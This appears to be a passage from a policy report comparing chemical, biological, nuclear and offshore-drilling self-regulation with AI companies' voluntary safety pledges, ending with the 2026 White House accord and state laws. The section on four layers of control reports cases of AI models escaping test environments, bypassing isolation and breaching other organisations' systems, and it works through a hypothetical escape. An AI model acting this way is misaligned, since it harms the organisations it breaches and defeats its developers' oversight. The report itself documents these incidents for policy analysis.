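The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic and only about 80 in 2020 and 2021. Its budget decision (2025) provides for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027, after the Indian delegation to the OPCW and others pressed for a return to 241. Even if all 41 inspections added since 2024 went to the largest group of plants, the share of them inspected each year would rise only to 4 per cent. That may deter an ordinary company, which would risk its whole business for one illegal order, but it is much less likely to deter a government that has decided to cheat.

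Governments' declarations can also be inconsistent or late. Exporting and importing countries both report trade in listed chemicals, so the OPCW can compare their figures. The figures did not match for 567 of the 807 transfers in 2023 that were large enough to declare. Many of the mismatches may be clerical, but a diverted shipment would be hard to spot among them. Of the 102 governments that reported in 2024 on the previous year, 26 missed the deadline.

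In 1997 Biden reassured brewers and others that plants making organic chemicals "through biological processes" would be exempt. Companies have since learned to make many more chemicals with engineered microbes and enzymes, and in 2024 governments were still discussing how to treat such production, along with highly potent drug ingredients. Industry is wary of letting the OPCW's role grow. The ICCA, the chemical industry's world federation, complains that some of the OPCW's work on chemical safety could imply that the industry is fundamentally unsafe.

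The worst known breach was by the Syrian government rather than a private company. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, but it kept part of its programme secret, and its forces went on using chemical weapons. Routine visits to declared factories could not have revealed the secret part. The inspections seem to have kept large private producers within the rules at modest cost, but there are so few visits that a clean record is only moderate evidence that nobody is cheating.

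### Drug companies and the biological weapons talks

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but provides for no inspections. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of the convention until defectors exposed it. In 1995 the parties began negotiating an additional treaty, called a protocol, to check compliance. Under the draft, governments would declare relevant sites, such as some vaccine plants, and could ask for an investigation if they suspected a breach. Inspectors would also visit declared sites without any accusation, sometimes choosing them at random.

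Drug and biotechnology companies objected mainly to these visits. Seachrist, reporting for the trade publication BioWorld, describes a letter in which their associations asked for a protocol with extensive declarations but only challenge inspections. They thought neither random visits nor visits to clarify a declaration would catch violators. The main American associations for drugs and biotechnology had both supported ratifying the chemical treaty, so they did not oppose all inspection.

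Drug companies had more to lose from a visit than most chemical companies did. A chemical manufacturer can cover a gauge, but a sample from a biotechnology company's fermentation tank may contain the engineered microbe itself, which a competitor could grow. A company could also suffer from a false accusation. Bailey told the Senate about an exchange of visits in which Americans accused a Russian drug plant of making biological weapons. Russian inspectors then visited an American company and told journalists, in Russian, that it was making biological weapons too. The American press did not report the claim.

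Biological weapons inspectors would also have been less likely than chemical weapons inspectors to find a breach. Making chemical weapons for military use takes tonnes of recognisable ingredients, and the OPCW can compare samples with a library of more than 4,700 chemicals. But a few bacteria can grow into a large batch within days, in the same equipment that makes vaccines, and the operator can sterilise the tank before inspectors arrive. Many dangerous microbes also occur in nature, so finding a trace proves little. The industry could therefore reasonably argue that random visits would put its secrets at risk for a small gain in security, although the visits might still have made it harder to hide a large programme behind a false declaration.

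### Why the United States rejected the protocol

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other parties that the United States could not support the draft protocol. He said it would not improve their ability to verify compliance and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk", in the words of a US government report of the speech (International Information Programs, *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives*, 2001). The talks collapsed that summer (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

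Concern about proprietary information, to which Wasil and colleagues attribute the American rejection, explains only part of it. The drug industry was willing to accept declarations and challenge inspections, so American negotiators could have satisfied it by insisting that the visits be removed. Instead, the Acronym Institute reports, they said that no changes could fix the text and rejected the whole idea of a legally binding protocol. The government had also departed from the industry's wishes earlier in the talks, when it circulated a discussion paper that allowed for clarification visits. The industry complained that this weakened the American position.

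The government had several reasons of its own. Mahley called the usual approach to arms control "not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2024). He also objected that some countries wanted to use the talks to abolish the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials. According to the Acronym Institute, he also criticised limits on investigating disease outbreaks and attempts to define the convention's terms. Inspectors might also have learned about American defences against biological weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that military secrecy had already caused more trouble than trade secrets in the chemical weapons talks.

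Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had determined the decision. He would probably have said so in any case, but the breadth of the rejection supports his claim. The government's own doubts about verification and security were probably decisive in 2001. The industry's opposition mattered more in the years before. It also left the protocol without an equivalent of the chemical association, whose support for inspections often surprised senators. NTI, an American security organisation, lists both industry scepticism and disagreements between governments among the obstacles to progress.

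Drug companies stood to lose much less if the United States stayed out of the biological protocol than chemical companies did if it stayed out of the chemical treaty. The chemical treaty was about to take effect with or without the United States, and its members would then restrict trade with outsiders. The biological protocol did not yet exist, and American opposition was enough to stop it, so there would be no members to shut American companies out of their markets. The United States also remained a party to the original biological weapons convention.

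Early involvement helped the chemical industry, but it resulted partly from the industry's other advantages. Companies that expect to lose little from inspections have more reason to help design them. The chemical companies then had more than a decade to turn a general fear of spying into specific rules about notice, access and samples. Drug companies took up similar work after the protocol failed. In 2004 CSIS, a Washington think-tank, published plans by more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers for trial inspections of drug and biotechnology plants, and cited the chemical companies as the example to follow.

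## Industry codes without a treaty: Responsible Care and the nuclear operators' institute

The Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied for weapons inspectors to visit its members' plants, but it let those members judge their own record on pollution and accidents. Its code on those subjects, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985. The American association adopted it in 1989, though no treaty or law required it. A decade earlier, after a disaster, American nuclear operators had founded a body to police themselves, and they let its inspectors into their plants.

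### A code after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's polls showed that only people within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful company could face protests and stricter laws because of a careless one. Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that associations have adopted such codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe.

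The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The code contained over 100 management practices but no limits on emissions. It required companies to keep reducing their waste but let them choose the targets, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled nobody when King and Lenox published the best-known evaluation, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This leniency was partly due to antitrust law, which restricts how far competitors may punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

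### Members' pollution

Since 1987 American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals. King and Lenox used the reports from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, to compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of its kind:

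relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size, industry and year

On this measure members improved slightly more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, but that test depended on the few firms that joined or left during the period. After 1990 the yearly rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. If so, it helped to improve the performance of those companies but not of its own members.

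Comparisons like these can mislead because companies choose whether to join. If companies that find pollution hard to reduce are more likely to join, the code will look less effective than it is. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, Dow Chemical might join because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, which would also bring its Louisiana plant under the code. The method is valid only if cleaner technology at one plant doesn't spread to the company's other plants.

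Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the code. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the difference equalled about four years of reductions. The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no difference on average, though some methods showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent. But none of these studies found that the code made its members cleaner on average.

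### Cover for poor performers

In 1990 the members of Responsible Care tended to be large, well-known companies that concentrated on chemicals. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than similar companies outside the program. King and Lenox explain this by *adverse selection*, in which a scheme attracts poor performers because outsiders cannot tell them from good ones. A company with a bad record gains most from the respectability of membership because it faces a greater risk of lawsuits and protests.

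In an invented example, membership is worth $1 million a year to a clean company and $3 million to a dirty one. Following the code would cost the clean company $0.5 million and the dirty one $5 million, while signing costs almost nothing. If nobody checks, the dirty company signs, changes nothing and gains $3 million. If the association checks and expels cheats, the dirty company stays out, because obeying would cost $2 million more than membership is worth. Strict checks would protect the label but would not make the dirty company cleaner, unless staying out also costs it something. An AI developer could likewise benefit from signing an unchecked safety pledge without changing its practices.

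The evidence for adverse selection is only suggestive. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990, or that clean ones left to avoid the association. Members may also have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

### Accidents and outside auditors

The code may have worked better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, counted accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 per cent reduction. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones, gave an estimate of only 0.66.

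The smaller estimate is easier to believe. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that the larger one implies members would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year without the code, compared with 1.1 for non-members. Members may well have run more dangerous plants, but a fourfold difference seems large.

The slides also offer a commercial reason why the same code might reduce accidents but not pollution. If this explanation is right, companies followed the part of the code that saved them money. Preventing accidents lowers insurance and liability costs, and often takes little more than managers' attention. Reducing pollution can require new equipment, and the law did not limit several of the chemicals that companies had to report.

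From 2005 the association, by then the American Chemistry Council, required outside auditors to certify every member. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. The most likely explanation is that auditors can only certify what a code requires, and Responsible Care required management practices but set no level for emissions. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024), nearly 1,200 plants now undergo these audits, and members have cut sulphur oxide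 emissions by 45 per cent since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 per cent. Without figures for non-members, neither change can be attributed to the code.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By the end of that year American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees (1994) argues in *Hostages of Each Other* that they acted because another accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them. Officials told Rees that before 1979 each company had operated in isolation.

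Unlike the reactor vendors' later principles on exports, INPO's standards were checked by inspectors. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the report of the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes the system in 2010, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. A team of about 20 people visited each site every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other operators for that inspection alone. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site watching people work, and then wrote a report. The plant had to respond with a plan to fix each problem.

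INPO graded every site from 1, the best, to 5. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in private and read out the grade for each site. An executive whose plant was graded 4 had to explain why on the spot. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

A poor grade also cost money, because operators insured their plants through a company they owned jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which saw the grades and charged lower premiums for better ones. No operator had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its insurance. King and Lenox, borrowing Rees's phrase, call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO met the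 NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

INPO could still fail for years to get a plant to improve. Its inspectors found declining performance at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in December 1984. They gave it the lowest grade a year later and a 4 in late 1986. The company's executives were defensive, and the plant kept running.

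On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut because operators had been sleeping on shift. *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order, but according to a letter from INPO's own president, Zack Pate, six General Electric engineers told the NRC about the sleeping after complaining to managers without success. Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, had hired the engineers to make its operators more professional. Staff later described rubber-band fights in the control room and an occasion when everybody there was asleep. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also blames managers for failing to identify and correct the problem.

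INPO had more influence on what happened next. The company's recovery plan concentrated on the plant, but INPO told a committee of the board that the trouble began at headquarters. In September 1987 INPO gave Peach Bottom the lowest grade again. In a letter to the committee dated 11 January 1988, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their posts while nobody at headquarters had. He also asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

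John Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January and wrote that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to TMIA, a campaign group. The NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988) records that the company introduced a new chief executive that April. The NRC let the plant restart a year later. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

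INPO therefore identified the problem more than two years before the regulator acted, but private grades did not fix it. Pate's letter probably helped remove the company's leaders because the plant was already losing money and could not reopen without the NRC's consent.

### How much credit INPO deserves

American nuclear plants became much safer on several measures after INPO began work. By 2010 they had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns each year, and the rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. Rees considers INPO a surprising success for self-regulation, and *Changing Business as Usual* largely agrees.

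It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC also imposed new requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators had their own reasons to avoid another accident. As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note, nearly every firm in a concentrated industry tends to join such a scheme at once, which leaves no comparison group. Researchers have the same difficulty with the tobacco convention. INPO's secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether plants with poor grades had more accidents or improved faster. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has complained that some inspections lacked rigour and that INPO depends on money from the companies it inspects. Rees's detailed history makes a good case that INPO contributed to the improvement, but it cannot show how much.

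### The same promise with different consequences

Both codes promised continuous improvement and relied on chief executives to put pressure on each other. A chemical company that ignored its code risked embarrassment at a meeting with other executives, while a nuclear operator also risked higher insurance premiums and a visit from an agency that could close its plant.

The two industries also differed in how their companies shared a reputation. King and Lenox point out that a chemical association can protect its members by improving the industry's image without reducing its pollution. Some large chemical producers, such as General Electric, barely shared that image because few people thought of them as chemical companies. Nuclear operators could not use publicity to undo a second meltdown, and they all needed a licence from the same agency.

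The nuclear operators also found it easier to cooperate. Their 26 chief executives could fit in one room, and government regulation limited competition between them, so they lost little by helping a weak operator. In 1996, only 160 of about 1,500 firms belonged to Responsible Care, though they owned about a third of the plants. The two industries differed in so many ways that these cases cannot show which difference mattered most.

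### An INPO for offshore drilling

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the worst offshore oil spill in American history. The commission that investigated it proposed a safety institute for drilling companies with inspections like INPO's. It insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's lobby group, which had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. It also noted that the government owned the oil and could make membership a condition of drilling. *Changing Business as Usual* acknowledges that copying INPO would be difficult. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while drilling companies keep changing their technology and worry that inspectors will reveal it to competitors.

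API set up the Center for Offshore Safety itself. In 2016 the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* repeated the call for an independent body and suggested separating the centre from API. The centre's director replied that it had already introduced several of the recommended programmes and that its members accounted for much of the industry's spending (*Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2016). API was still running the centre in 2022 (Winter, *Safety first, safety always*, 2022).

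Companies with about two-thirds of offshore production now take part in API's centre, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). Companies with over 90 per cent of production voluntarily share safety data with a separate, neutral, government-funded body, which suggests that some companies will cooperate without joining the centre. Fear of lawsuits has slowed this sharing. Blatt (2023), in *Measurement and Management of Systemic Risk in Gulf of Mexico*, contrasts the offshore industry with aviation, where stronger legal protection helped airlines share reports of near misses.

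The National Academies judged that most of the industry had become better at managing catastrophic risk, partly because of new government safety rules. But the industry had made no collective effort to improve its safety culture, and the data were still too poor to measure how far the risk had fallen.

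## What AI companies have promised and how far they have kept it

Like the chemical companies behind Responsible Care, AI companies began with voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven of them made eight commitments to the White House. Leading developers have since signed three more accords, and only the European one is backed by the threat of a fine.

| Accord | Signatory companies | Main duties | Who checks | Penalty |
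|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | Test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect models from theft, label AI-made images and sound, report publicly | Nobody | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI | Publish a safety framework with limits on acceptable risk, and stop if a model cannot be kept within them | Nobody, though companies report on themselves | None |
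| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Most large Western developers, but not Meta; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security | Assess and reduce severe risks, document models, respect copyright, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines under the EU's AI Act |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Each company's own auditor and board | None |

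### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House commitments. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

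The fullest study of whether companies kept these commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Wang, Huang and their co-authors divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, they split the promise to protect models from theft into three questions: whether the company describes its cybersecurity for models, has a programme to detect disloyal staff, and limits model access to employees who need it.

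Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. A company's overall score is simple:

score = indicators met ÷ 30

OpenAI came first with 25 indicators, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77 per cent. Apple came last with 4 indicators, or 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent, but it varied greatly between commitments.

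| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Using AI for major social problems | 35% |
| Testing models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |

The score for labelling is too high, because half the companies made no models that produce images or sound, so they passed automatically. The other eight still averaged 84 per cent.

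A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on securing weights, and the average score was 17 per cent. Both figures include a zero for Palantir, a data analysis company, but one of the study's tables gives it full marks, which would raise the average to 23 per cent. With either average, securing weights was the commitment with the least public evidence behind it.

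Companies did best where disclosure helped them sell their products. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and only they showed that they had tested for every danger the commitments listed. Chemical companies under Responsible Care may have behaved similarly, reducing accidents, which cost them money, but not pollution.

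The study measured disclosure, so a company with excellent security that published nothing would score zero. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security systems in detail. However, at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have revealed more without helping thieves.

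The scoring was lenient in other respects. Some promises were so vague that the researchers gave credit for any reasonable step, even if the company also did something that undermined the promise. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, even though both had more than 15 months to act. The researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places. As the largest or most safety-conscious developers, they might have scored well without signing. The scores are also almost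 two years old, and the companies have since released far more capable models.

### Safety frameworks and the promise to stop

Companies signed the Seoul commitments at an international summit in May 2024. These went further than the White House commitments in that each company agreed to publish a framework defining an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies chose their own thresholds and, unlike banks that use internal risk models, did not need a supervisor's approval.

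The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then and finished its framework that August. Late in 2025 METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks. Ten were original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined the commitments later. METR's list did not include IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi or Zhipu AI. More than a third of the original 16 had therefore apparently missed the deadline by many months, and they faced no consequence under the Seoul commitments.

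A company formally adheres by publishing a framework, but compliance would require it to stop when a model crosses the threshold. Several companies changed that part of their frameworks before it could be tested.

### Four developers revise their pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, publishes a regular AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

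The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

The grades reflect the views of reviewers who were already worried, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, two prominent critics of the companies' approach. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, even though customers can add their own safety controls. But neither objection affects the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a company's framework.

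Anthropic's change was the most striking because its pledge had been the firmest. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to make them safe. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral promise. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. Anthropic still promised to delay development, but only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

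OpenAI had given a similar reason in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. It said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first check that relaxing them did not meaningfully add to the danger, and it would announce the change. Google's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 likewise argued that its precautions would protect society only if other developers took similar ones.

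These arguments are about leakage. Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each create a 1 per cent chance of a disaster every year, or about 3 per cent in total. If one pauses, the total falls to about 2 per cent. But if the other two rush to win its customers and the risk from each rises to 1.5 per cent, the total returns to about 3 per cent, a leakage rate of 100 per cent. A pause by one company is pointless only if leakage is about that high.

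Leakage that high is possible. It happened with bribery where members' firms competed most closely with outsiders, and frontier AI developers compete very closely. But the companies' claim about their rivals is a judgement that they have not backed with measurement. They also had rivals when they made the original pledges, and a promise that lapses whenever a competitor refuses to match it is unlikely to restrain anyone in the circumstances it was written for.

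Critics made a broader complaint in November 2026, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group. They called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

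The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to speed up, so they presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Tegmark also chairs the institute that publishes the AI Safety Index, so the statement and the index are not fully independent criticisms. The index ranked Anthropic above every other company it graded, but both judgements can be right, since the best company in an industry may still break its promises.

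### Four layers of control

In June 2026 a US executive order set up testing of AI models before their release, but developers can legally decline it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute examine their models.

A series of accidents then increased pressure for something stricter. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents, including a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OpenAI model had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

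On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord is less than 400 words long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
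2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

Suppose a model escapes from a test and enters another company's network. The controls should have stopped it or raised an alarm. If they didn't, the internal team should find out why, the auditor should judge whether the fix is adequate, and the board committee should insist on a better one if it isn't. But if the committee does nothing, nobody outside the company has a duty to act.

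Trump called the accord "morally binding". AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, now part of SpaceX, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". It also reports that Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked who would punish companies that failed to comply, though he thought they could not easily ignore a public code while calls for regulation were growing. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. The accord's text leaves room for this, allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

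More than 30 people attended the lunch where the executives agreed the accord, but only six companies signed it. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were there. Microsoft's absence matters because it develops its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had proposed and drafted the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

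The signatories included both Anthropic, which came first in the July index, and xAI, which failed it, so a company's signature tells a customer little about its safety. Deutscher also points out that the companies had already adopted several of the practices they promised. In that respect the accord resembles the reactor vendors' principles of conduct.

Companies can also have controls that don't work. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach. If the report is accurate, staff had noticed a problem but could not get it fixed, as happened to INPO's inspectors at Peach Bottom.

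### What the companies have done since September

The accord originally had no timetable. The White House created a task force to oversee it, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had adopted its charter. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed the first deadlines.

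By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a weaker promise from the White House about the board, that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance.

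These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone will be able to see in January whether a company has announced an auditor. But they cover only appointments, plans and meetings, with no deadline for finishing an audit (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), and the pledges remain voluntary. The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist, and each company will write its own standards. An auditor may then have to confirm that a company meets a standard that requires very little. Responsible Care's outside audits probably had the same weakness.

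The accord does not define who counts as an independent auditor either. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads an auditing firm, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different quality. An auditor could assess controls it had helped to design, or accept a scope so narrow that it left out the main dangers. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave this gap. Financial auditors spent decades developing rules on conflicts of interest for the same reason.

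By 6 December, the only public evidence of implementation was a charter and a list of dates. The companies may have done more in private, but outsiders could not yet point to an audit, a published standard or a fault fixed because of the accord.

### Promises that became law

Several earlier promises have fared better because governments turned them into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories had promised. The framework must describe how the company secures the weights of unreleased models, which was the weakest commitment in Wang and colleagues' study. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

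The California law allows fines of up to $1 million for a company that breaks its own framework, a penalty the Seoul promises lacked. But the company writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes and explains the change. A developer can therefore drop a pledge to pause without breaking the law, as long as it follows that procedure.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the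 law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois will require by law, a year later, roughly what the six companies promised in September's third layer.

The EU combined a law with a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The code of practice describes one way to meet these duties. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign still have the same legal duties and must show by other means that they meet them. Mistral signed, which committed it to writing a safety framework. METR had not found such a framework from Mistral under the Seoul commitments.

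The European Union's fines can also be much larger than New York's. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. A $1 million fine in New York would equal about 15 minutes of that company's turnover.

Private lawsuits may add another penalty. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs allege that the company violated a California law on computer access and cannot excuse itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims" of this kind.

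Governments have not agreed on binding international rules. AFP reports that over 20 governments, including Germany and Canada, signed a declaration in September 2026 calling for compulsory tests and outside reviews of leading models. The United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not sign.

The promise to stop is the furthest from becoming law. California requires companies to describe how they would handle a dangerous model, but sets no level of danger at which they must stop training it. The EU comes closest, since the Commission can require a developer to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. The developer could still train the model and use it elsewhere.

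## What AI companies stand to gain and lose, and how they lobby

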